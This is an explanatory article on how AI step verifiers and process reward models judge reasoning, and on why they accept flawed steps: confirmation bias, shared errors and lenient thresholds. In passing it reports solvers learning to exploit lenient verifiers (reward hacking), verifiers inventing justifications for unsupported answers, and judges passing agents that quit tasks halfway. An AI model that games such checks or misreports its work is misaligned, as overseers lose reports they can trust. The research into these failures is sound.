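# Checking AI reasoning steps with tools, and the confirmation bias of verifiers that read only the model's output

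## What a step verifier does and how its errors are counted

Large language models usually work through a hard problem in written steps before answering. A step verifier is a model or program that judges whether each step is correct. Developers use step verifiers to pick the best of several solutions, to guide a search for a good one, and to train the solver, the model that writes the solutions. Most step verifiers are themselves language models, and many of them accept too many wrong steps. One suspected cause is confirmation bias, a verifier's tendency to accept the claims it is shown. Some researchers try to counter this by connecting the verifier to tools, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or a second model that looks at an image, so that it can base its verdict on something besides the text under review.

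*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a short solution that shows what a step verifier has to do. The problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solver, a small open model, first states that the cosine repeats every 360 degrees and then correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Its third step uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs. The algebra that follows is tidy but leads to 28, when the right answer is 152.

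To judge the third step of a solution, a verifier reads the problem and the first three steps. It returns either a label (correct, incorrect, or sometimes neutral for a step that does no reasoning) or a score between 0 and 1, which the developer turns into a label with a cutoff. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, sets the cutoff at 0.5 and treats the first step that scores below it as the solution's first error.

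The simplest use of these scores is best-of-N, which samples N solutions, combines the step scores of each into one number, and keeps the solution with the highest. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, averaged the step scores over eight sampled solutions and raised the results of a model with 78 billion parameters by 5.9 points across seven benchmarks of reasoning about images. A verifier can also score unfinished solutions, so that a search can save computation by dropping weak branches early. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that such a search used substantially more computation than best-of-N without improving on its results, and that the scores grew less reliable deeper into a solution. In reinforcement learning, the step scores serve as rewards. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, explain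 that this gives the solver feedback at every step, whereas a check of the final answer gives it one signal for the whole chain. However, a wrongly accepted step does more harm in training than in selection, because the solver learns to repeat it.

### What information each kind of verifier can reach

A process reward model (PRM) is a step verifier that developers have trained to score or label steps. In its scalar form it computes

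r = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ)),

where x is the problem, s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far, f is the trained network and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output is a bare number, with no reason attached.

A generative verifier writes an analysis before giving its verdict. The score is often the probability that the model assigns to "yes" rather than "no" after the analysis. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical analysis of a solution to a problem about a 4 by 2 by 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. The verifier recomputes the surface area of the original block as 40 and accepts the first step. It initially expresses doubt about the second step, but accepts it after working out that the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones.

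This kind of analysis can help considerably. When Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, switched the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort, its score for judging steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. The generative verifier does more analysis than the scalar PRM, but both draw only on the problem, the solution and what they learned in training.

A tool-integrated verifier can get new information by calling code, search, a proof checker or another model. In *TIM-PRM*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a verifier for problems with images. For each step, it writes a plan, optionally sends a question to a separate vision model and analyses the reply, then gives a verdict. In one example, the solution adds up sales figures from a heatmap. The verifier asks the vision model for the four values, gets 119, 177, 116 and 159, confirms that they sum to 571, and accepts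 the step. A generative verifier for images can also look at the heatmap, but it does so with the solver's figures already in its context. The separate vision model reads the heatmap without seeing those figures, though it may still misread it.

### Labels from rollouts

Training a PRM takes many labelled steps, and experts are expensive, so researchers usually use rollout labels instead. A language model completes the solution several times from the step in question, and the share of completions that reach the known answer becomes the step's label. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, made this more efficient with Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the sampled completions in a tree for reuse, and with a binary search, which finds the first error by testing the midpoint of the solution, then the midpoint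 of the faulty half, and so on. A rollout label reflects whether the solution can still succeed from a given step, so a wrong step can look right if the model repairs it later, and a correct step can look wrong if the model fails later.

How often this happens depends on the labelling rule. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 completions per step and labelled a step correct if at least one reached the right answer. Suppose a step is wrong, but each completion independently has a one in ten chance of repairing it. The step is then labelled correct 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If a step is sound but the problem is so hard that each completion has only a one in fifty chance of success, the step is labelled incorrect 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶).

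Those figures are invented, but the measured noise is also large. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout labels with human labels on a set of mathematics steps. The two agreed on between 61% and 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the completions, and the larger models did no better than the small ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how noisy labels affect the trained verifier. A PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5 at finding errors. One trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled samples scored 40.1, and one trained on those same samples with labels from a language model acting as judge scored 46.5.

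In best-of-8 selection the order reversed, with the rollout-trained PRM scoring a point higher than the human-trained one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-N scoring, which counts any solution with the right final answer as correct and so doesn't penalize a verifier for tolerating flawed steps. Best-of-N results are therefore weak evidence about step verification.

Some of a PRM's errors probably come from bad rollout labels, and these errors include rejecting sound steps as well as accepting flawed ones. Kuang and colleagues manually examined 57 steps that VisualPRM, Wang and colleagues' verifier, had misjudged. It had given low scores to 19 harmless opening steps that restated the question and to 6 sound final steps, and Kuang and colleagues think the rollout labels probably caused both kinds of error. Another 20 errors came from misread images and 8 from gaps in knowledge.

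### Acceptance rates, benchmarks and F1 scores

A candidate is whatever the verifier is judging, which can be a step, an answer or a whole solution. The true acceptance rate (TAR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. A perfect verifier has a TAR of 1 and a FAR of 0. A verifier that accepts everything also has a TAR of 1, but its FAR is 1 too, so a high TAR alone is weak evidence that a verifier is good. Many papers call the TAR the "true positive rate" and 1 − FAR the "true negative rate".

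A verifier's error rate depends heavily on whether errors are counted by step or by whole solution. If a verifier accepts each correct step with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, it will accept every step of a correct ten-step solution only about 60% of the time. Counting by solution also allows an outcome that can't occur with a single step, in which the verifier correctly rejects a flawed solution but blames the wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats this outcome as a separate category.

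Three benchmarks recur in this research.

- ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade school to Olympiad level, and the verifier must name the earliest wrong step or declare the solution free of error.
- Hard2Verify has 1,860 steps from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, leading models of 2025, wrote for recent competition problems, with an expert's grade on every step.
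- VisualProcessBench, which Wang and colleagues published along with VisualPRM, has 2,866 solutions to problems with images and 26,950 steps that human annotators marked correct, incorrect or neutral.

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify differ in difficulty. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) that scores 78.3 on ProcessBench scores only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The benchmarks also differ in what counts as a wrong step. If a solver computes x = 2 when x should be 3, the next lines may be valid algebra on a false value. The Hard2Verify graders marked every step that depends on a mistake as wrong, while ProcessBench labels only the first error. The ProcessBench annotators also dropped about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed on the labels, so the most debatable cases are missing from the benchmark.

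Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to problems from the hardest of the benchmark's four sources. A verifier that assumes the steps are correct whenever the final answer is correct would misjudge about half of the latter.

Researchers mostly summarize a verifier's performance with some version of F1, but two different quantities go by that name. On ProcessBench, F1 is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. Pandit and colleagues call the same formula "balanced F1". A verifier that accepts everything scores 0. For flawed solutions, ProcessBench gives credit only if the verifier names the exact step where the error occurs. The FAR therefore can't be calculated from that accuracy, because a rejection that blames the wrong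 step counts as a failure but isn't a false acceptance.

VisualProcessBench results are usually reported as macro F1, the average of one F1 score for correct steps and one for incorrect steps. The F1 score for correct steps is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "correct" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of correct steps that receive that verdict). The score for incorrect steps is calculated the same way. Based on the benchmark's step counts, a verifier that accepts every step gets about 41, so a score of 50 is close to useless here, though it would be respectable on the other benchmark.

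First-incorrect-step identification is a stricter measure, because a verifier gets credit only for finding the exact step where the solution first goes wrong. In tests by Kuang and colleagues, VisualPRM had a macro F1 of 55.9 but a first-incorrect-step score of 9.9.

Scores from different papers rarely match, even on the same benchmark. Kuang and colleagues count neutral steps as correct. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) excludes them and pools the steps from all sources to compute its overall score. VisualPRM scores 55.9 in Kuang and colleagues' tests and about 62.2 in the comparison in *VRPRM* (2025), a gap larger than many of the improvements such papers report.

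### Sensitivity and threshold

A lenient verifier has a high TAR and a high FAR, and a strict one has a low TAR and a low FAR, but neither pattern shows how well the verifier tells correct steps from incorrect ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of grading AI judges by accuracy, because a judge that rejects more may be better at telling right from wrong or may only be stricter.

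Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates the two. Imagine that each candidate gives the verifier some amount of evidence in its favour, and that the verifier accepts when the amount exceeds a threshold. Correct candidates produce more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two group averages in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With acceptance as the response, the estimators that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out become

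d′ = z(TAR) − z(FAR)

c = −(z(TAR) + z(FAR)) / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative c means a lean toward accepting, a positive c a lean toward rejecting. (Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the response, so their signs run the other way.)

The table compares two invented verifiers. For the last two rows, 90% of the steps they judge are assumed to be correct, roughly the proportion in VisualPRM's training data.

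| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Criterion c | −0.95 | +0.16 |
| Harmonic mean of TAR and 1 − FAR | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Macro F1 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Verifiers A and B tell correct steps from incorrect ones almost equally well. But A is very lenient and B is slightly strict, and this difference alone puts B nineteen points ahead on one summary score and A well ahead on the other two.

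If A is made stricter until its false acceptance rate falls from 0.60 to 0.20, and d′ stays the same, its true acceptance rate drops to about 0.71, so A now has the same rates as B. If a tool instead gives A facts it lacked, and the false acceptance rate falls to 0.20 while the true acceptance rate stays at 0.95, d′ rises to 2.49. Stricter judging changes only c, while new evidence should raise d′. A gain in F1 alone doesn't show which of these happened.

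Zhou and colleagues report a real example of the ambiguity. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, prompting a small Qwen model to be more critical raised its accuracy on flawed solutions from 17.9% to 22.2% but lowered its acceptance of correct solutions from 96.4% to 76.7%. The F1 score still rose from 30.2 to 34.5.

The formulas assume that both groups have the same spread. If they don't, d′ calculated from a single pair of rates changes with the threshold, so small differences in d′ between a strict and a lenient verifier mean little. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a corrected measure and an alternative, collecting graded confidence, which shows performance across many thresholds at once. A mathematical proof contains most of what a checker needs, so analyzing it for longer may raise d′ even without outside evidence.

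### Confirmation bias and two explanations for it

In psychology, confirmation bias is people's tendency to seek out and interpret evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. In a verifier, it is a tendency to accept a claim because the claim or its context is in view, whatever the evidence. Kuang and colleagues give the example of a solution step that says "The graph is a parabola". Reading that sentence makes the verifier more likely to judge the step correct, whatever the image shows. Answer confirmation bias is the special case in which a verifier accepts flawed steps because the final answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that some reasoning models solved the problem on their own, found that the answers matched, and then endorsed the faulty steps or invented a justification for them.

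A high false acceptance rate doesn't by itself show confirmation bias, because a verifier also accepts many wrong steps if its threshold is lax or it doesn't know the mathematics. To show confirmation bias, an experimenter has to hold the claim and the evidence fixed and vary only the text the verifier reads. If the text pushes the verifier equally toward accepting right and wrong claims, the criterion c falls and the sensitivity d′ doesn't change. If the push is stronger for wrong claims, d′ falls too. Text can also push toward rejection. Chen and colleagues found that detailed accounts of how a model had checked its work made some overseers reject more.

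A verifier may accept too many errors for two reasons. The solution's text may sway it, in which case the same model would have reached the right fact or answer without seeing the solution. Or the verifier may share the solver's mistakes, since models with similar training can have the same gap in their knowledge or misread the same figure. In that case, it would have made the same error even without seeing the solution. Both explanations can apply to one model, in proportions that vary with the task.

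The two causes call for different remedies. If the verifier accepted the false cosine rule only because it looked plausible on the page, it should be enough to ask the verifier, without showing it the third step, which angle between 0° and 180° has the same cosine as 208°. If the verifier shares the solver's false belief about cosines, it will give the same wrong answer, 28°. A calculator exposes the mistake in either case, because it gives −0.88 for cos 208° and +0.88 for cos 28°.

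## How reading a solution biases its verifier

Testing whether a correct final answer makes a verifier overlook bad steps requires solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues built a dataset of 1,001 such solutions, called VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning). They started with sound solutions to grade-school and competition problems and inserted one of four flaws into each.

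- Missing premise: they deleted a fact from the problem, so that nobody could solve it any more, but kept the solution, which still uses the fact.
- Missing step: they deleted an essential step from the solution.
- Shuffled steps: they put the steps in random order.
- Circular reasoning: they had a language model rewrite the solution so that it asserts the answer in academic-sounding prose without deriving it.

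In two control sets of 861 solutions each, sound reasoning comes with a right answer and faulty reasoning with a wrong one. The verifiers graded every solution from 0 to 3, using a rubric and six graded examples. Any grade below 3 for a flawed solution counted as catching the flaw.

The verifiers were nine reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Each solved at least 94.7% of the problems itself, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound controls, and caught at least 97.4% of the wrong-answer controls. On VAIR, OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of the flawed solutions and GPT 5 caught 51.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught the most, 83.4%.

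A language model wrote the wrong-answer controls, so the models being tested might have recognized them by their style. Sun and colleagues therefore generated 240 more that imitate the style of the original solutions. The five models they retested still caught between 89% and nearly 100% of them.

They also gave the task to 195 adults in the United States, with the same rubric and examples. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions to other problems. People got 80.8% of the problems right and caught the flaw in 74.5% of the VAIR solutions. This drop is much smaller than GPT 5's, but the comparison somewhat favors people, because they saw only grade-school problems and the models did worse on competition problems. People also rejected about 17% of the sound solutions, while no model rejected more than 9.5%.

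People's sensitivity (d′) on VAIR works out to about 1.6. GPT 5 accepted 48.4% of the flawed VAIR solutions, and every model accepted between 90.5% and 96.6% of the sound solutions, which puts GPT 5's d′ between 1.35 and 1.87. So GPT 5 told sound solutions from flawed ones about as well as people did, and much of its low score comes from a lenient threshold for accepting solutions. Leniency alone can't explain why it accepted so many VAIR solutions, because no model accepted more than 2.6% of the wrong-answer controls. Either the VAIR flaws are harder to see or the right answer biases the model toward accepting the solution.

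### Evidence that the right answer is responsible

In one VAIR problem, the task is to find how many toy trucks Jeff has, given that he has 60 vehicles in all and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites invented laws, such as a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and declares that the number must be 20, without showing any calculation. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks. In its analysis, it wrote and solved the equation t + 2t = 60 and credited the student with this argument, although the student had written no such equation. It dismissed the invented principles as unnecessary terminology.

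Sun and colleagues call this forced rationalization, in which a verifier detects something odd and invents a reason to accept it. In blind endorsement, the verifier misses the flaw. The matchbox case is less clear-cut than it looks. Among the jargon, the solution does include a true and easily checked statement, that 20 is the only whole number that gives 60 when added to its double. A strict grader would still deduct marks because the solution doesn't show how to arrive at 20, but a lenient grader could reasonably accept it.

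Sun and colleagues measured how common these behaviours were by having another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, label the verifiers' written analyses, though for closed models it saw only summaries. On VAIR, verifiers often solved the problem independently before endorsing or rationalizing the faulty steps. The rationalizing largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

These labels are rough, agreeing with human labels on about three-quarters of a sample of 100 analyses. The labelling prompt also defined independent solving as solving the problem and then glossing over the student's steps, so the category includes the fault by definition. People labelled only 38 of the 100 analyses as independent solving. In the other 62, as in the matchbox case, the verifier went through the solution line by line, so re-solving the problem is only one way verifiers go wrong.

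Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's internal activations, for the open model GPT-oss-20B. They trained it on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. The probe distinguished new examples of these two groups with about 89% accuracy, but its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. As the model analyzed such a solution, the probe's estimated probability that the reasoning was valid rose from near 0.5 at the start to above 0.8 just before the verdict.

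However, the probe's training data included only sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed solutions that it had rejected. The probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict, and would then fail on flawed solutions that the model accepted. Sun and colleagues trained another probe with those solutions included, and it still did little better than chance on them.

But their breakdown by type of flaw is hard to reconcile with that result. On shuffled solutions, GPT-oss-20B's verdicts were right 22.8% of the time, while a probe was right 84%. If both figures describe comparable solutions, the probe must have flagged at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model accepted. The model therefore seems to have represented the disorder internally even in many solutions it accepted.

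The most direct evidence comes from causal patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions with right final answers that a model had accepted, and added 1 to each answer without changing the reasoning. They ran the model on the altered text, saved its activations at the answer, and inserted them while the model judged the original, so that it processed the right answer as a wrong one. When they patched every layer, GPT-oss-20B changed its verdict to "incorrect" in 55.6% of cases, and two small Qwen models did so in 52.2% and 80.5%. Patching a single layer changed between 14% and 47% of verdicts.

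This shows that the answer strongly affects the verdict, but not that the right answer kept the verifier from finding the planted flaw, because a wrong answer is itself a good reason to reject a solution. In one published example, the patched model rejected an algebra solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and its quoted reasons don't mention the empty argument. A cleaner test would hide the answer and check whether the verifier names the flaw.

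### Whether a missing or shuffled step is always an error

People did little better than chance on the solutions with missing steps, even with the rubric, perhaps because these solutions are often easy to follow. In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives 25 miles as the distance between the stops, omitting the subtraction of 15 from 40. DeepSeek R1 identified the gap, attributed it to mental arithmetic by the student, and gave full marks.

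Every written solution leaves something out, and whether a gap is an error depends on how much detail the reader expects. The order of steps is also partly a convention. In one of the six graded examples, a shuffled solution gets 1 mark out of 3, so a model that accepts shuffled steps has failed to follow its instructions, though it may still have understood the mathematics. Penalizing shuffled steps makes more sense for a PRM, which has to judge whether each step follows from the ones before it.

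GPT-oss-20B missed flaws most often in these debatable categories. It caught 93.7% of the circular solutions and 68.2% of those with a missing premise, but only 41.1% of those with a missing step and 22.8% of the shuffled ones. Sun and colleagues interpret the gap between probe and verdict on shuffled solutions as answer confirmation bias. It could equally mean that the model detected the disorder but treated it as unimportant.

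Studies of proof grading suggest that AI judges give too many marks both because they mark leniently and because they fail to follow the argument. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes AI judges that were too generous when a student's solution took a plausible approach or reached a correct result. In two of its cases, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too many marks, which suggests a lenient marking policy more than a failure to see the error. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, argues that how strictly judges mark is only part of the problem. Its judges failed to trace the logic from hypothesis to conclusion, and gave credit for coherent mathematics that was irrelevant to the question.

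Missing premises are the least debatable of the four flaws, because the problem has no answer without the deleted fact. They are also the hardest to explain by independent solving, because a verifier can't recompute the answer to an unsolvable problem. The verifier may have taken the missing fact from the solution, as it might take "The graph is a parabola" on trust. Or it may have memorized the original problem, because the two main source benchmarks have been public since 2021. On these solutions the probe did about as well as GPT-oss-20B's own verdicts, so there is no sign that the model held information that its verdicts didn't reflect.

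The patching results are good evidence that answer confirmation bias exists, but the VAIR scores are a poor measure of its size because they also reflect leniency about presentation and ordinary failures to notice a flaw.

### Trained step verifiers on the same solutions

Sun and colleagues also tested three PRMs and Jev, a model that grades the whole solution at once. The four caught between 69.5% and 93.8% of the wrong-answer controls but only 41.6% to 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored highest on both sets. It caught 91% of the circular solutions and 49% of those with a missing step.

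Seeing the right answer can't explain all of these errors, because a scalar PRM's score for an early step can't depend on a final answer it hasn't reached. Sun and colleagues suggest two other causes. A PRM may give too little weight to earlier steps, and so give a high score to a step that is fine in itself but that nothing before it supports. Rollout labels may also be at fault, because a strong model can easily fill a gap or fix the order of the steps and still reach the right answer. The PRM would then learn the preference for right answers from its training labels.

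*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points to a simpler cause, imbalanced training data. Even failed solutions usually contain several correct steps before the first error, so correct steps outnumber wrong ones. A process reward model trained on this data learns to score steps too high, whatever the final answer.

### Why recomputing the answer can make matters worse

Suppose a verifier uses a code interpreter to solve the whole matchbox problem again. The interpreter returns 20, which is correct and matches the solution, so the verifier has one more reason to accept a solution that derives nothing. A verifier that accepts whenever the recomputed answer matches would reject every wrong-answer control, but it would also accept every VAIR solution whose problem is still solvable. Checking the arithmetic line by line wouldn't expose the gap in Henry's bike trip either, because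 the only calculation shown, 60 − 20 = 40, is right. To find the gap, the verifier would have to check what the 25 follows from.

Only experiments can show how much a matching result would sway a verifier that also reads the steps, but tests with marking schemes suggest that reference material can have this effect. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), smaller graders with a marking scheme tended to compare the proof with the scheme's wording and inflate the marks. Without the scheme, they inspected the proof more closely. In one case, the model Kimi-K2.5 gave full marks on every attempt to a proof that a human had given 2 marks. Grading the proof without the scheme revealed four structural errors. Larger models didn't show this effect and used the scheme to distribute marks properly.

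The practical harm of this bias depends on how often right answers come from bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found mismatches between answer and reasoning to be extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but an AI judge assessed the reasoning and may have had the same bias. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) used human graders on olympiad-level problems and found correct answers in 80.1% of solutions but sound reasoning in only 39.7%. Similarly, in ProcessBench, flawed steps behind right answers were rare in grade-school problems and common in the hardest ones. Checking only the answer is therefore least informative on hard problems, which is where developers most need a step verifier.

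In training, the solver can learn to exploit such a check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) advises against training a model's reasoning on an outcome-only signal, because that signal is "blind to reasons". In its experiments, solvers learned to exploit verifiers that erred toward acceptance, while verifiers that erred toward rejection only weakened the training signal. This evidence comes only from small models and one type of rule-following task.

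### Agreement bias in judging agents

Verifiers also accept too much when they have no written reasoning to read. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) studied models that judge agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by clicking, typing or moving a robot arm. The verifier gets the instruction, screenshots and a list of actions, but not the agent's explanations. The paper calls this over-acceptance "agreement bias".

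Andrade and colleagues used 910 web tasks, such as shopping and posting on a forum, 369 tasks in desktop software, and one robot task, hanging a tool on a hook. For the web and desktop tasks, scripts that inspect the final state decided whether the agent succeeded. They repaired faulty scripts for the web tasks, which raised the scripts' accuracy against human labels from 85% to 98% on an outside set of agent runs.

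The table gives results for five verifiers on the web and desktop tasks combined, with d′ and the criterion c calculated from the published rates.

| Verifier | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 66% | 1.34 | −1.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 60% | 1.50 | −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 45% | 1.68 | −0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 36% | 1.64 | −0.46 |
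| GPT-5 | 86% | 22% | 1.85 | −0.15 |

Four of the models that Andrade and colleagues tested caught fewer than half of the failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite caught only 34%, although their summary puts the low end at 50%. The stronger models in the table are somewhat better at telling failures from successes, and much less lenient.

In a typical error, the agent is told to buy the cheapest product of some kind. It searches for the product, puts the first result in the cart and stops, without comparing prices or checking out. The verifier accepts this and writes a justification. Some of the scripts accept similar shortcuts, so a strict verifier can lose points for correctly rejecting them.

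Changing the prompt didn't fix the problem. Andrade and colleagues tried 28 scoring templates, including ten-point scales, lists of true-or-false statements, and reworded or reordered criteria. Scores stayed bunched at the top, and the models rarely chose "uncertain" when it was available. Offering only a choice between success and failure made the results worse. Verifiers judged more than 70% of runs successful, compared with 57% according to the scripts.

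Sampling more verdicts didn't help either. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each web task eight times, its individual verdicts on failed runs were right only 48% of the time, too rarely for a majority vote to improve on them. Asking the model to write out its reasoning raised the share of failed runs it detected from 44% to 47%, and using its built-in thinking mode raised it to 55%.

Adjusting the verifier's cutoff had a larger effect. Andrade and colleagues used the share of "success" verdicts among the eight samples as a score and fitted a new cutoff to labelled examples. Failure detection rose from 41% to 68%, but the acceptance of real successes fell from 92% to 77%. The verifier's d′ rose only from 1.18 to 1.21, which means it had become stricter but hardly better at telling failures from successes.

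The bias persisted when a different model had produced the behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of failures by an agent built on the same model and 63% of failures by an agent built on GPT-4o. It may accept its own mistakes more readily (own-error dependence), but the GPT-4o agent was also weaker, and its failures may have been more obvious. Neither agent was built on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet it showed nearly the same gap, catching 28% of the first agent's failures and 42% of the second's. The difference in the agents' strength could therefore explain most of the gap.

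A verifier that accepts too much flawed work is less useful as a supervisor. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the web agent's work and sent it back to fix mistakes, the agent's success rate rose only from 45% to 46%. On the robot task, success fell from 24% to 16% with the verifier in place, though over 50 runs that is only four fewer successes.

Most of these measurements don't vary what the verifier sees, so they don't establish confirmation bias. In one comparison that does, the models caught far more failures when they wrote down a task's requirements before seeing what the agent had done. Writing them down with the agent's behaviour already in view barely helped. The models had the relevant knowledge but used it poorly once they had seen the agent's work. Access to a tool didn't make up for this, as Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 44% of failures on the web tasks with web search and 47% without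 it.

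## Errors that the solver and the verifier share

A model that checks its own answers is the extreme case of a verifier that shares the solver's mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or where a finding lies. Six small open vision-language models, which take images as well as text, each answered questions from five datasets and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. In this audit, called VeriMap, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average.

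They also accepted about 81% of their right answers, so their average sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.3, compared with 1.85 for GPT-5 when it judged agents. The false acceptance rate (FAR) ranged from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision, mostly because some models were more lenient than others. All six were poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with a d′ between about 0.2 and 0.5.

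### Whether verifiers favour their own errors

To separate own-error dependence from general leniency, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had all six judge each answer without knowing which model wrote it. They fitted a statistical model to the 122,364 verdicts. It accounts for differences in how lenient the verifiers are and how plausible each model's errors are.

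The result for each verifier is an odds ratio, which is the odds that it accepts its own wrong answer divided by the odds that it accepts another model's wrong answer. All six verifiers were more likely to accept their own errors, with ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu to 8.53 for MedGemma. If a verifier accepts half of other models' errors, a ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 90%.

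This doesn't show that the models recognize their own writing and favour it. In a smaller test that included right answers, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. Jin and colleagues take the gap between these figures as evidence of more than a general preference for one's own output. But much of the gap comes from one model, Gemma 4, and three of the six models showed almost no gap or the reverse. A simpler explanation for both figures is that a verifier in effect compares each candidate with the answer it would give itself, so it tends to accept its own answers, right or wrong, and to reject other models' answers that differ.

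### Swapping the image and hiding the answer

Jin and colleagues next tested whether the verifiers relied too little on the image. They replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset, nearly always one with the same type of question, and asked for a new verdict. On average, the verifiers repeated 66.4% of their false acceptances and 70.4% of their true acceptances. A repeated verdict doesn't prove that the verifier ignored the image, because two similar scans may show the same finding. But acceptances of right and wrong answers depended on the image about equally, so this dependence did little to expose errors.

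Cropping the image to the relevant region didn't clearly help the verifiers either. In 194 cases where the dataset marks that region, cropping lowered their acceptance rate by 14 points for wrong answers and 24 points for right ones. The test used only 42 distinct images, too few to show whether cropping made the verifiers worse.

The other intervention was to hide the candidate and ask the model the original question again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. By a stricter count over 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct.

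Hiding the candidate answer rarely led these models to answer correctly, but this is weak evidence against anchoring on the text as the main cause of false acceptance. Each model had produced its wrong answer without seeing a candidate, so hiding the candidate repeated the original task and was almost certain to produce the same error. The result shows that the errors are stable rather than random. A better test of anchoring would use questions that the verifier answers correctly on its own and show it another model's wrong answer.

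Jin and colleagues also used the second answer as a verifier, accepting a candidate when the two agreed. This method accepted about 90% of wrong answers and about 95% of right ones, compared with 73% and 84% for ordinary verification. The d′ was just under 0.4 for both methods. For models checking their own work, hiding the candidate therefore made the check more lenient but didn't change how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

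The text does have some influence, though. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted a candidate answer but gave a different one when the candidate was hidden. When they presented each answer in turn as the candidate, the model accepted both in 187 cases. In 68 of the 255 cases, the two answers were "yes" and "no" to the same question about the same image. The model accepted both in 63 of those, so its verdict there did not depend on which answer it was shown.

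Both explanations therefore hold in VeriMap, but shared error explains more cases. In about three-quarters of the wrong answers, the model would have made a matching mistake without seeing the candidate. Anchoring could have misled it in the remaining quarter.

### Own errors in text and in stronger models

VeriMap's 71% may not apply to other settings, because the models were small, the answers were short, and medical images are unusually hard for such models. On samples of general images, five models had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 points lower. Judging a claim about a scan also takes nearly the same skill as reading the scan, while some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve.

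The closest counterpart for text, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), covers 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers more often when the answers came from themselves or their own family (models of the same series), and slightly less often when they came from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Verification helped most in mathematics and logic, and less in factual recall, where checking an answer mostly requires already knowing it.

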